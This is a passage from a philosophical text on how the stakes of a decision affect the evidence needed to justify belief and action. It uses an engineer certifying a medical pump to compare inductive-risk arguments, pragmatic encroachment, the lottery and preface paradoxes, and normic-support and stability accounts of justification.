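Lewis and Gardiner both hold that more possible failures become relevant as the stakes rise, but neither quantifies this. The engineer needs something more definite, because the regulator will ask why she stopped testing when she did. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about how the stakes affect the evidence a person needs, and decision theory offers a formula. Philosophers separately dispute whether the stakes also affect what a person *knows*, and they have tried to settle this partly by experiment.

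### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers accepted that moral values influence which problems scientists study, but denied that values should influence how scientists judge evidence. According to Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, they reserved the "context of justification", in which scientists test a hypothesis, for reason and evidence alone. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot keep values out of this testing.

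1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. Therefore making value judgements is part of a scientist's job.

We want to be very sure that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a poison before we accept that claim. We accept a batch of belt buckles on much weaker evidence because a faulty buckle does little harm. Philosophers now call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*. Statisticians decide how much of this risk to accept whenever they choose a significance level. A test at the 5 per cent level will report an effect up to one time in twenty when a drug has none. Rudner quotes a statistician who admits that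 the customary levels have no firm theoretical basis.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew a different lesson from similar examples. He suggested that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all, but should work out how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. He did not claim that this position was fully satisfactory. Suppose that tests on a sample make it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That might justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children. The hypothesis does not specify a use, so there is no single measure of how bad it would be to accept it wrongly. The difficulty is worse with a scientific law, since people will rely on it in a great variety of decisions.

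Rudner had anticipated the suggestion. He argued that to report that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.98 is to accept another hypothesis, that its probability is 0.98, which still requires a value judgement. This does not follow, because a person can be 98 per cent confident of something without accepting any claim about her own confidence. The argument is stronger for published figures, since anyone who publishes one has decided that her data and methods are good enough. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions.

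Rudner and Jeffrey disagree less about the pump than they seem to. Jeffrey allows that in quality control the context usually shows which action is in question. By signing, the engineer puts pumps into hospitals, so signing is an action, and even on Jeffrey's view somebody has to weigh the consequences first. He would object to a certificate with the word "safe" but no stated use.

### How probable is probable enough?

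Jeffrey weighs consequences by multiplying the value of each of an action's possible outcomes by its probability, summing the results, and choosing the action with the higher total. In his example, a person wonders whether the ice on a lake will hold. She thinks it is four times as likely to hold as to break, and an afternoon's skating would be as good as a soaking would be bad, so she should try it.

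In general, let *p* be the probability that a claim is true. Let *B* be what a person gains by relying on it if it is true, and *C* what she loses by relying on it if it is false, both compared with not relying on it. On average, relying on the claim brings her

> *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

This is above zero when *pB* is greater than *C* − *pC*, or in other words when *p*(*C* + *B*) is greater than *C*. So she should rely on the claim only if

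> *p* > *C*/(*C* + *B*).

For the skater, *B* and *C* are equal, so the threshold is 0.5, and her 0.8 is comfortably above it.

Suppose that certifying a safe pump brings a gain of 1, and certifying an unsafe one a loss of 99. The engineer then needs a probability of safety above 0.99. Her bench tests brought it to 0.989, and passing more of them would not raise it, so she cannot certify the pump on those tests alone. The X-rays raised it to 0.998, which is enough. But if the loss is 999,999, she needs a probability above 0.999999. Her doubt must then be below one in a million, and it is still about one in 450. Five more inspections as good as the X-rays would be enough if each caught four in five of the bad chips that had passed all the earlier ones. That is a lot to hope for, since a copy good enough to pass one inspection will probably do well in the next.

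The formula also shows that "high stakes" is a misleading phrase, because the threshold depends on the ratio of *C* to *B*, not on how far apart the outcomes are. *Stakes, Scales, and Skepticism* (Francis, Beaman and Hansen, 2019) adopts a definition on which the stakes of an action are the gap between how things go if the claim is true and how they go if it is false. If the gain and the loss are both a million, that gap is large, but the threshold is still 0.5. Jeffrey finds reasoning of this kind in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates defends inquiry although he cannot be sure that it leads to knowledge. If knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort of seeking it, inquiry is rational even when the chance of success is one in a thousand.

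So refusing to certify the pump is not always the cautious choice. Suppose hospitals would otherwise use drips that nurses adjust by hand, and that these kill patients too. The gain from certifying a safe pump is then larger. If that gain is 100 instead of 1, and the loss from certifying an unsafe pump is still 999,999, certification requires a probability of about 0.9999 that the pump is safe, which allows a hundred times as much doubt as before.

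### When nobody can agree on the loss

*Safe* is false whether one patient dies in twenty years or thousands do. *C* therefore has to be an average loss over the different ways of being wrong, weighted by how likely each is. If the loss would be 10 in nine cases out of ten and 10,000 in the tenth, the average is 1,009, and nearly all of it comes from the rarer case, which has the least evidence behind it.

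Rudner gives the extreme example of the first atomic bomb test. Before the test, the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be confident that the bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Rudner wondered what probability they had demanded, why they had not demanded a higher one, and whether anyone had put the question to them in that form. Such a reaction would have killed everyone alive, and on some views the loss would also have included everyone who might have lived later. Francis and colleagues remark that stakes have no obvious upper limit, since we can always describe a worse disaster.

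When *C* is much larger than *B*, the rule allows a doubt of roughly *B*/*C*. Someone who rates the loss a thousand times higher than her colleague does will therefore tolerate only a thousandth as much doubt, even if they agree about all the physics. If the loss is rated high enough, no calculation can provide the certainty required. A physicist may calculate that the chance of a runaway reaction is one in a billion, but the chance that she has made a mistake somewhere is surely greater than that.

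Calling the loss infinite does not help, because any doubt at all would then rule out the test. But if losing the war to an enemy with the same weapon would also be an infinite loss, any chance of that would rule out holding back too, and the rule could not guide the decision.

Another response is to do without probabilities. Jeffrey discusses the *minimax* rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed for cases where nobody can justify a starting probability. Under this rule, we adopt the policy whose worst expected loss is smallest. If the engineer never signs, her worst expected loss is *B*, which she forgoes when the pump is sound. If she signs whenever the pump passes its tests, her worst expected loss is *C*, because a pump with a bad chip always passes. Of these two policies, never signing is therefore better under minimax whenever *C* is larger than *B*, however rare counterfeits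 are. Jeffrey calls the rule a counsel of extreme conservatism, and Wald showed that it usually amounts to assuming the least favourable starting probabilities.

### Who gains and who loses

The calculation so far has combined the gain and the loss as if one person received both. Suppose the company receives the whole gain of 1. If the pump kills, the company loses 9 in compensation and lost sales, while patients and their families lose 90. If the company counts only its own gain and loss, it needs a probability of only 0.9 that the pump won't kill. The threshold rises to 0.99 when everyone's losses are counted. At 0.989, the company would profit on average by signing, but the patients' expected loss would be larger than that profit.

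If Jeffrey's scientist just reports the probability, the people who bear the loss can apply their own threshold. This works well when they are few and well informed. But a certificate goes to thousands of hospitals, some of which will use the pump for salt water and others for morphine, and an unconscious patient cannot apply a threshold. Someone has to choose one for people who were not asked, and if the company chooses, it will know its own losses best. Rudner advised making such value judgements openly, because scientists who ignore them will still make them, but haphazardly. For the engineer, that would mean stating the use she had in mind and the values of *B* and *C* she assumed, so that the regulator could challenge them.

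### Two readings of the bank cases

The formula has no term for knowledge, but some philosophers think it bears on knowledge too. Their favourite evidence is a pair of stories that Keith DeRose made famous. In Gardiner's version, Loren and Hiram each drive past a bank on Friday, see a long queue, and decide to pay in a cheque on Saturday instead. Each remembers seeing customers there on a Saturday six months ago. Loren's rent is not due for two weeks, but Hiram's is due on Saturday, he is already behind, and he may lose his home if the payment bounces. Plausibly Hiram is making a mistake by waiting and Loren is not, although they have the same evidence.

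Jeremy Fantl, Matthew McGrath and Jason Stanley conclude that stakes can affect whether a person knows something, a view known as *pragmatic encroachment*.

1. A person may properly use a claim as a reason for acting if, and only if, she knows it.
2. Loren may use the claim that the bank will be open on Saturday as a reason for driving home, but Hiram may not.
3. So Loren knows that it will be open, and Hiram does not.
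4. They differ only in what is at stake, so what is at stake can decide whether someone knows.

*Purists* hold that only factors bearing on truth, such as evidence and skill, can turn a true belief into knowledge. They usually reject step 1. On their view, Hiram may know that the bank will be open and still have good reason to join the queue, because knowing something does not always justify staking one's home on it. A purist can also say that the danger makes Hiram less sure, so he no longer has the firm belief that knowledge requires.

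Encroachment has odd results for the pump. A nursing school that uses the pumps only on dummies may know that the model will never give a fatal overdose, while a hospital that uses them on patients does not, even if both have read the engineer's reports. Knowledge can also depend on the available options. Suppose that *C* is 50 and *B* is 1, so the threshold is about 0.98. If the engineer can only sign or refuse, her probability of 0.989 for *Safe* is enough, and by step 1 she knows *Safe*. If the company then buys an X-ray machine that costs 0.01 to use and catches four in five bad chips, using it saves about 0.44 on average, so she ought to use it before she signs. But if she could treat *Safe* as a settled reason for action, she would have no reason to look for bad chips. So by step 1 she no longer knows *Safe*, even though the only change is that she can now check the chips.

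Defenders of encroachment can accept this and say that someone who ought to keep checking does not yet know, which is a natural thing to say about an engineer. Purists must also accept an awkward consequence, since on their view it can be true that "we know that this pump is safe, but we ought to test it further before anyone uses it." A purist regulator therefore cannot approve the pump just because the manufacturer knows it is safe.

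Philosophers also disagree about whose stakes count. For Stanley, the stakes that matter are those of the person who is said to know. An engineer who would lose nothing by a patient's death could then know *Safe* more easily than a colleague who would go to prison for it, which is the reverse of what a regulator wants. Gardiner also lists the people affected by the believer's actions among those with something at stake. DeRose and other contextualists look mainly to the person who says "she knows", so when the regulator judges the engineer's claim, his concern for patients can raise the standard she has to meet.

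### Do ordinary speakers follow the stakes?

DeRose considers everyday talk about knowledge the best evidence for contextualism, and Stanley also relied on verdicts he expected ordinary speakers to share. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, Rose, Machery and colleagues gave each of 4,504 people, at nineteen sites in fifteen countries, one of two versions of a bank case. In both versions, a man called Bob, who was at the bank two weeks ago on a Saturday, says, "I know the bank will be open," and it will in fact be open. In one version the deposit is not urgent, and in the other he will be in a very bad situation if he misses it.

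After excluding the 22 per cent who misjudged how important the deposit was, Rose and colleagues found that 85 per cent of the low-stakes group called Bob's statement true, against 82 per cent of the high-stakes group. People sometimes say that a character "knows" something when they are only describing how things seem to him, so the researchers also asked whether Bob knows or only thinks he knows. The figures fell to 63 and 58 per cent. Both differences are statistically significant because there were so many participants, but they are small. The first question produced a significant effect only in Spain, Britain and Japan, and the second only in Germany and the United States. For each question, chance alone would produce about one significant result across the nineteen sites.

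Francis and colleagues tested much higher stakes than a bounced cheque, which is arguably a minor harm. In one of their six stories, a researcher called Elaine follows a checklist to make a vaccine. In the mildest version, a mistake would give one volunteer something like a cold, and in the worst it would kill a hundred people after days of excruciating pain. Their 97 participants agreed about equally strongly in every version that Elaine knew she was making the vaccine correctly.

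The results change when researchers ask how much evidence a character needs. Ángel Pinillos told participants about Peter, a student checking an essay for typing errors, and asked how many times he must proofread it before he knows that there are none. The median answer was two when little depended on the essay and five when a lot did. Francis and colleagues asked another 109 people similar questions about their own six stories, and the number of checks rose with the stakes. In the vaccine story, the number levelled off between fifteen deaths and a hundred, although the formula would cut the permitted doubt to less than a sixth of its previous level if the loss were proportional to the deaths. The answers also depended on wording. When asked how often a character could check and *still not know*, people answered in 22 per cent of cases that she would never know, compared with 2 per cent when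 asked how often she must check before she knows.

Pinillos, in *Bank Cases, Stakes and Normative Facts*, takes these findings as evidence that everyday attributions of knowledge depend on stakes. Rose and colleagues are unconvinced, because Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer found that the effect in Peter's case persists when "believes", "guesses" or even "hopes" replaces "knows". People may simply think that Peter *has to* check more often when more depends on it, which no purist denies. Porter and colleagues used both kinds of question in a larger study, *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, which covered seventeen populations across eleven countries, and found the same split. Stakes made no difference when the evidence was fixed, but they did when people said how much evidence was needed. People's beliefs about what knowledge requires seem not to match how they use the word "know".

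A newer method does find sizeable effects with the evidence fixed. Dinges and Zakkou (2021), in *Much at stake in knowledge*, asked people to imagine having said "I know the bank will be open tomorrow", then asked whether they stood by it. The share who withdrew the claim was 9.8 per cent when they learned nothing new, 48 per cent when they learned that a lot depended on it, and 96.1 per cent when they received evidence against it. Shurakov (2025), in *The Stakes Effect*, repeated the experiment with 600 people and added a version in which the participant had said that somebody else knew. Raising the participant's own stakes led more people to withdraw the claim in both versions. The effect in the added version counts against Stanley's view as well as purism, because the other person's stakes had not changed. A second experiment, which first checked whether participants agreed with the original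 claim, again found an effect.

Purists can still reply that someone who will no longer stand by "I know" may only be unwilling to have others rely on her word, and may not think that she never knew. The experiment does not separate these two explanations, but it puts people in a position much closer to the engineer's than the earlier studies did, because they have to vouch for their own claim instead of judging somebody else's.

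### From usage to warrant

Rose and colleagues accept that their results have little bearing on a theory of knowledge that makes no claim about how people talk. The experiments can strengthen or weaken only the argument that starts from what ordinary speakers would say about the bank. The argument from step 1 does not depend on what speakers would say, because a philosopher can hold that knowledge licenses action for reasons unrelated to surveys.

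If people say that someone "knows" something almost as readily when a home is at risk as when nothing is, then a hospital that reads "we know that this pump is safe" cannot infer that the manufacturer applied a stricter standard because lives were at stake. The hospital has to ask for the probability that the pump will fail and the losses the manufacturer assumed a failure would cause.

The purist and her opponent agree, however, that how much evidence the engineer needs before she signs depends on how bad a mistake would be. A survey about the word "know" could not show otherwise. Even if every participant had said of all four versions that Elaine knows her vaccine is right, evidence that justifies risking one volunteer's cold might not justify risking a hundred deaths.

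## Is a high probability of safety enough?

The *threshold view* gives the simplest standard for how much evidence the engineer needs. It holds that a belief is justified when its probability on the evidence reaches a set level, which can be higher where a mistake would do more harm. Philosophers also call this view Lockean, because Richard Foley found hints of it in John Locke's discussion of degrees of assent. If the threshold is 0.99, the engineer may believe *Safe* once all the possibilities in its failure space have a combined probability of 0.01 or less. It makes no difference whether ten thousand faults share that probability or one fault accounts for all of it. Once the bench tests and X-rays have brought *Safe* to 0.998, the counterfeit chip accounts for all the remaining probability, and the engineer may believe *Safe* without having excluded a bad chip.

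The rate claim contains a second probability, which is easy to confuse with the threshold. "Fewer than one fatal overdose in ten million uses" is a statement about the pump, and 0.99 would be the probability of that statement given the engineer's evidence. She can be 99 per cent sure that deaths are that rare and still assign a 1 per cent probability to the pump killing someone every day.

### One premise and a hundred

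The threshold view preserves closure for a single premise. If *p* entails *q*, then *q* is true in every situation in which *p* is true, so

> P(*q*) ≥ P(*p*).

If *p* entails *q* and *p* reaches the probability threshold for belief, *q* reaches it too. With a threshold of 0.99, an engineer who gives *Safe* a probability of 0.998 may believe both *Safe* and *No Bad Chip*, since *No Bad Chip* is at least as probable. A reviewer can still use closure to challenge *Safe*, because a single lethal fault with a probability above 0.01 puts *Safe* below 0.99.

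On the threshold view, the engineer may believe *No Bad Chip* even if her tests gave her no reason to believe it. The pass on the bench made it slightly less probable, but its probability is still 0.989, which exceeds a threshold of 0.98. Closure therefore holds in this case even though the warrant from her tests does not transmit to *No Bad Chip*.

With several premises, closure fails. Suppose a hazard analysis lists 100 independent hazards, any of which would be fatal, and the engineer has excluded each of them with a probability of 0.99. She may believe of each hazard that it is absent. But the probability that all of them are absent is

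> 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366,

so it is more likely than not that at least one is present. To reach 0.99 for the whole list, she needs a probability of about 0.9999 for each hazard, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.990. Her doubt about each one has to shrink from one in a hundred to about one in ten thousand.

Hazards are often not independent, and then nobody may multiply in this way. A weaker rule, known as Boole's inequality, always holds. Let ε₁, ε₂ and so on be the probabilities that each hazard is present. Then

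> P(all absent) ≥ 1 − (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε₁₀₀).

Adding up the probabilities of the separate hazards counts every situation with two or more hazards at least twice, so the sum is never less than the probability that at least one hazard is present. If the engineer is 0.9999 sure that each of the hundred hazards is absent, the probability that all of them are absent is at least 0.99, however the hazards are related. If she is only 0.99 sure of each, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.99. It is 0.99 if a common cause produces either all the hazards or none, and 0 if it is certain that exactly one hazard is present and each is equally likely to be the one.

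Only the total doubt matters, so she can divide the permitted amount unequally among the hazards. If she reduces her doubt about 99 of them to 0.00001 each, perhaps by proving that the software has certain properties, she can leave the last at 0.009 and still have a 0.99 probability of safety overall.

A common cause reduces the risk here only because each hazard on the list is fatal by itself. It increases the risk when a death requires several things to fail together. If the pump's alarm and cut-off valve each fail once in a thousand times, independently, both fail together once in a million. If both depend on the same battery, they may fail together once in a thousand. The flood at Fukushima Daiichi was a common cause of this kind.

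### The lottery and the preface

The case in which the probability falls to zero is a version of a paradox that Henry Kyburg published in 1961. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and exactly one winner, the probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999. With a threshold of 0.99, a person may believe that it will lose, and she may believe the same of every other ticket. If multi-premise closure held for justified belief, she could combine these beliefs and justifiably believe that no ticket will win, although she knows that one will. Raising the threshold does not help, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because a large enough lottery would bring the paradox back for any threshold short of certainty.

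Something similar could happen to the engineer. Suppose the supplier admits that exactly one chip in a delivery of a thousand is counterfeit, nobody can tell which, and the company has already built each chip into a pump. Each pump then has a 0.999 probability of containing a genuine chip. If the regulator asks for a separate certificate for each pump and sets a threshold of 0.99, she can sign all thousand, even though she knows one of them is false. But she cannot sign a single certificate covering the whole delivery, because she knows it contains a counterfeit.

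David Makinson's 1965 paradox of the preface does not depend on a lottery. An author has checked and believes every statement in her book. In the preface she writes that the book must still contain mistakes, because all her earlier books did. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, yet they cannot all be true. A long hazard report resembles the book more than the lottery, since nothing guarantees that any entry is wrong. The engineer merely knows that people who compile such reports make mistakes. If each entry independently has a 0.99 probability of being correct, the probability of at least one error exceeds 0.99 in a report of 459 entries. On the threshold view, the engineer may then believe every entry and also believe that at least one is wrong.

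These paradoxes force us to reject either multi-premise closure or the claim that some probability short of one is enough for justified belief. Kyburg rejected closure. This is attractive for hazard analysis because signing off each of a hundred entries then does not amount to signing off the whole analysis, and someone has to calculate how much doubt the entries leave together.

But people form beliefs partly to reason from them. If the engineer has to go back to the probabilities whenever she combines two beliefs, it is hard to see what she gained by forming the beliefs. Someone who agrees with Jeffrey might say she gained nothing and should report only the probabilities. Philosophers who want to keep both belief and closure need a further condition on belief, and a group of legal cases suggests that probability was the wrong condition anyway.

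### The gatecrasher

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described the best-known of these cases in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers sue one spectator, and their only evidence against him is that he was there. A civil court is supposed to find against him if it is more likely than not that he didn't pay, and the probability that he didn't is 0.501. Most people still think he should win.

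A higher probability does not seem to remove the problem. Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, imagines a riot in which a hundred people carry televisions out of a shop and only one of them has paid. The police catch Joe with a television and know nothing else about him. He is 99 per cent likely to be a thief, but convicting him on that basis would seriously wrong him. If an eyewitness testified that Joe stole the television and the police then found it in his home, a court might well convict him, even though witnesses lie and make mistakes and the probability of his guilt might be lower than 99 per cent.

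Courts have reasoned this way. In 1941 a bus forced a driver to swerve into a parked car in Winthrop, Massachusetts. She did not get a clear look at the bus, but only one company ran a bus line on that street, so the bus was probably theirs. She sued the company and lost. The state's highest court held that it was not enough that the "mathematical chances" somewhat favoured her claim. But in 1980 a Michigan court held the car-hire company Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, because Hertz owned 90 per cent of such trucks, although Smith doubts that this evidence was purely statistical. Some lawyers reject the intuition itself. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, argues that statistics alone should be enough even for a criminal conviction.

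Smith thinks Joe's case raises a puzzle about belief as well as punishment. In his view, someone who has only the statistics is justified in believing that Joe is *very likely* a thief, but not that he *is* one. The same seems true of believing that a lottery ticket will lose, where fairness is not at issue. So Joe's case may still be relevant to the engineer, even though condemning Joe is wrong partly because it is unfair to him, and nobody can be unfair to a chip.

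### Smith's normic support

*Justification, Normalcy and Evidential Probability* (Smith 2012) proposes an alternative to the natural view that justification requires the risk of error to be small, though not zero. The alternative relies on a notion of normality that does not reduce to how often things happen. On this account, evidence gives a claim *normic support* if it would be less normal, in the sense of requiring more explanation, for the evidence to be true and the claim false than for both to be true.

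If a witness says Joe stole the television and he didn't, there must be some explanation, such as that she lied or mistook him for someone else. But if the evidence against Joe is only statistical and he turns out to be the one person who paid, no special explanation is needed, because somebody paid and it could just as easily have been him. So her testimony normally supports his guilt, while the statistics do not, however high the probability.

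Littlejohn (2020), in *Justification knowledge and normality*, restates the view as the claim that a person has justification to believe something if it is true in the most normal situations in which she has her evidence. He also quotes Smith's example of how normality differs from frequency. Tim may normally be home by six even if he is not home by then very often, provided that something such as a traffic jam explains why he is late.

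In this form, multi-premise closure clearly holds. If each of several claims is true in all the most normal situations, they are true together in those situations. The lottery is not a counterexample, because any ticket's winning would be equally normal, so nobody is justified in believing that any particular ticket will lose. Likewise, once the supplier confesses that exactly one chip in a thousand is counterfeit, the engineer is not justified in believing that any particular pump's chip is sound.

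The list of 100 hazards shows a drawback of normic support. Suppose the presence of any one hazard would call for an explanation, because it would mean that a checked program was wrong or that a sensor had stuck after passing inspection. Then the engineer's evidence normically supports the absence of each hazard and, by closure, the absence of all of them. She is therefore justified in believing that the pump has none of the hazards, although the probability of this is only 0.366. Smith accepts that people can be justified in believing things that are probably false, but a regulator could not accept this as a standard for signing certificates.

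The conflict also arises with a single hazard. Suppose an engineer is assessing two pumps. Pump A has an uninspected chip from a delivery of ten thousand, exactly one of which is bad. An expert has examined and approved pump B's chip, but the supplier is so unreliable that the chip still has a one in a hundred chance of being bad. If B's chip is bad, the expert's mistake needs an explanation, whereas a bad chip in A would just be bad luck. So the engineer is entitled to believe that B's chip is sound but not that A's is. Yet any patient who understood the figures would choose pump A, because its chip is less likely to be bad.

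Smith's critics have also questioned whether his account gives the right results in court. Blome-Tillmann, in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, offers a counterexample and concludes that normic support neither explains why courts distrust bare statistics nor resolves the gatecrasher paradox. Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, considers "cold hits", in which the police find a suspect by searching a database for a DNA profile that matches one from the crime scene. Smith holds that a cold hit does not normically support guilt. Di Bello replies that if this is right, virtually no other evidence that courts use normically supports guilt either.

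Di Bello's objection also applies to the engineer's instruments, because random noise affects every measurement. If an innocent person's DNA can match by chance without any special explanation, then a bad pump can pass a test in the same way, and no test report normally supports *Safe*. Smith could reply that a false pass does call for an explanation, even if it is only that there was a lot of noise that day. He would then have to say why a coincidental DNA match does not call for one.

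### Leitgeb's stable belief

Hannes Leitgeb has tried to keep multi-premise closure while still connecting belief to probability. He requires a person's belief to be *stable*, meaning that its probability must stay above one half whatever she learns that is compatible with it. A more cautious person can set a higher threshold.

When there are finitely many possibilities, a claim is stable if each possibility in which it is true is more probable than all those in which it is false put together. Even evidence that ruled out all but the least probable of the possibilities in which it is true, and none of those in which it is false, would then leave it more probable than not. On Leitgeb's theory, a person believes exactly what follows from one stable claim. The person's beliefs are therefore consistent and closed under inference from any number of premises, and each is at least as probable as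 that claim.

In the lottery, each ticket has the same chance of winning, so no single possibility outweighs any other, and the person may believe only that some ticket will win. After the pump's X-rays, *Safe* has a probability of 0.998, which easily outweighs the remaining 0.002, so the engineer may believe that the pump is safe.

If each of the 100 hazards on the list has a 0.99 probability of being absent, the probability that all are absent is only 0.366. This is less than half, so she may not believe that all are absent. The weaker claim that at most one hazard is present also fails the test, because any particular situation with exactly one hazard has a probability of only 0.0037, while the situations with two or more have a combined probability of 0.264. The only informative claim about the number of hazards that passes is that not all 100 are present at once. If she can raise each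 figure to 0.9999, she may believe that all the hazards are absent. The change comes suddenly, at about 0.9931 for each hazard, where the probability that all are absent passes one half.

The result also depends on how finely she divides the possibilities. Suppose she splits *Safe* into five hundred equally likely situations, according to which drug the pump delivers and on which ward. Each then has a probability just under 0.002, too little to outweigh a bad chip. She may no longer believe *Safe*, although she has learned nothing about the pump. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life. Douven and Rott report that Rott supported this charge by calculating how likely a randomly chosen assignment of probabilities is to allow a person to believe anything informative. An otherwise similar theory by Hanti Lin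 and Kevin Kelly did much better.

### Goodman and Salow on normality and probability

Goodman and Salow, in *Belief revision normalized*, start from an idea close to Smith's, that people are entitled to believe that their circumstances are not especially abnormal. Smith separates normality from probability, but Goodman and Salow derive normality from probability in *Knowledge from Probability* (2021).

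1. Fix a question and list its possible answers.
2. Rank the answers by their probability on the evidence. The more probable an answer is, the more normal it is.
3. Starting with the most probable, collect answers until their total probability reaches a threshold. If several answers are equally probable, take all of them or none.
4. Believe that the true answer is among those collected.

Suppose someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. An observer considers how many flips this will take, and the threshold for belief is a probability of 0.99. The answers "one" to "seven" have a total probability of about 0.992, so she may believe that heads will come within seven flips. If the first flip lands tails, she should allow for seven more, up to the eighth. She then has to give up her earlier belief, although nothing she saw contradicts it.

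The recipe also allows knowledge of regularities. Suppose a person draws a coin from a bag that holds one fair coin and one with two heads, and it lands heads a hundred times in a row. Goodman and Salow hold that she can then know she has the two-headed coin, even with a threshold of 0.99999999. This is a reply to anyone who thinks that no finite record can support a general claim, but it relies on the starting probability of one half that the set-up supplies.

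Knowledge requires more than rational belief, because what a person knows must be true. If her situation is abnormal, she cannot know that it is normal. Goodman and Salow (2022), in *Epistemology Normalized*, illustrate the limits of what a person can know with a man whose cheap scale reads 175.4 pounds. He learns only that his weight is within an interval around that figure, and the interval depends partly on his actual weight.

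For the list of 100 hazards, suppose the question is which of them are present. If each has a 0.99 probability of being absent, the probability is 0.366 that none are present, 0.370 that one is, 0.185 that two are, 0.061 that three are and 0.015 that four are. The engineer has to include all five possibilities to reach a threshold of 0.99, so she may believe that at most four hazards are present. This belief is more informative than what stability allowed her and, unlike the belief that there are none, very probably true.

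If she asks about hazard 17 alone, however, she may believe that it is absent, and likewise for each of the others. Goodman and Salow avoid the paradox by holding that "know" and "believe" are relative to a question. Closure holds for any number of premises as long as the question stays the same, but there may be no single question relative to which she believes everything she believes relative to different questions. In one example, ten people each flip a coin until it lands heads. With a threshold of 0.75, someone who asks how long the whole experiment will last may believe that it will take between three and six rounds, while someone who asks for the exact result of every coin may believe only that it will take between one and fourteen.

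The recipe has one result that Goodman and Salow themselves find odd. Suppose a million people hold a thousand lottery tickets each and Alice holds 999. Alice is the least probable answer to the question of who will win, so a person may believe that she will lose, but may not believe this of anyone else. An engineer could dismiss the least likely of many almost equally likely hazards in the same way. Goodman and Salow prefer to add the condition that an answer may be dismissed only if it is *much* less probable than some other.

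A more serious difficulty is who chooses the question. If the question is "Is the pump safe?", the account reduces to the threshold view, on which a true belief with a high enough probability counts as knowledge. Goodman and Salow acknowledge that this standard may be too easy to meet, and they call the problem of what determines the question urgent. The problem is less severe for a certificate, because the regulator can fix the question in advance. The regulator should ask about the whole list of hazards at once, since a manufacturer allowed to ask about one hazard at a time can report a hundred successes.

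### A fault that is pure chance

The accounts also differ over faults that occur at random with a known probability. Suppose a particle from space can hit a memory cell in the pump's controller and cause a fatal overdose, and the probability that this ever happens to a given pump is one in a million. The table shows whether, on each account, the engineer may believe that a particular pump will never have this fault, assuming a threshold of 0.99 where an account uses one.

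| Account | May she believe it? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold view | Yes, and the fault uses up a ten-thousandth of the permitted doubt | A threshold above 0.999999 |
| Normic support | No, if a strike would be plain bad luck | A shield that ought to stop such particles, so that its failure would need explaining |
| Stability | Yes, if the only possibilities are "fault" and "no fault" | Dividing "no fault" into more than a million equally likely situations |
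| Goodman and Salow | Yes, if the question is whether the fault will occur | A question with no answer more probable than the fault |

The threshold view permits the fault only up to a certain number of pumps. The probability that at least one pump has the fault is just under 0.01 for ten thousand pumps and about 0.095 for a hundred thousand. The engineer's absolute claim covers every pump of the model, so she could be warranted in making it when the company starts selling the pump and lose that warrant because the company sells many more.

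On Smith's account, the fault remains open even if its probability is one in a trillion. This standard may look absurdly strict for a machine only because the engineer is making the wrong kind of claim. Suppose each pump performs a thousand infusions in its life. The fault then kills about once in a billion uses, which is well within the rate claim. If the rate claim is read as being about the underlying chance of failure, her evidence can normically support it, because a much higher chance of failure in a controller of this design would need an explanation. She doesn't have to rule out the fault to sign the rate claim, because that claim already allows for it.

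### Rare catastrophes

Catastrophes are usually abnormal, so an account that lets people disregard abnormal events seems to let them disregard catastrophes. TEPCO's managers doubted that a 15-metre wave would come, and might have defended themselves by saying that it would be very abnormal.

Smith has a partial defence. On his account, what counts as normal depends on the evidence, not on what usually happens. TEPCO had an official assessment that a great earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench. If trenches of that kind produce such earthquakes from time to time, one off Fukushima would need no more explanation than one further north. So the managers were not justified in believing the wave would not come, however rare such waves are. The defence does not cover disasters that would need special explanation, such as fraud by a trusted supplier or a fatal mistake in a program that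 several experts have approved. Smith's condition sets no limit on how probable these may be.

Another reply separates belief from action. The engineer may believe *Safe* because of its normic support and still pay for X-rays, because what she should do depends on the probabilities and the stakes. This protects the patients, but it also means her justified belief doesn't affect whether she may sign. Smith's *Decision theory and de minimis risk* (2024) does, however, apply normality to decisions, using it to model risks that people may properly ignore.

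Someone could instead require both normic support and a high probability. A court could then not convict Joe on statistics alone, and the engineer could not sign for a pump with a 0.366 probability of being safe. But the combined standard does not preserve multi-premise closure, which was the reason to prefer normic support to the threshold view. A hundred claims can each have normic support and a high probability even though their conjunction is improbable.

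Goodman and Salow's account, like the threshold view, limits the total probability of the possibilities a person disregards. Neither limit depends on how bad those possibilities are. Suppose one model of pump has a 0.009 probability of killing a single patient, and another has a 0.005 probability of killing ten thousand through a fault that strikes every pump on the same day. With a threshold of 0.99, the engineer may believe that either model is safe, and the second is more likely to be safe. The expected number of deaths is 0.009 for the first model and 50 for the second.

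If a regulator raises the threshold for both models, he demands as much evidence against one death as against ten thousand. He could instead require a probability of at least 0.99 that the pump will never give a fatal overdose, and at least 0.999999 that it will never kill more than a hundred people. The first model meets both thresholds if its only fault is the one that can kill a single patient. The second model meets the 0.99 threshold but fails the other, because its probability of killing more than a hundred people is five thousand times what the regulator allows.

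## How far can testing speak for failures never seen?

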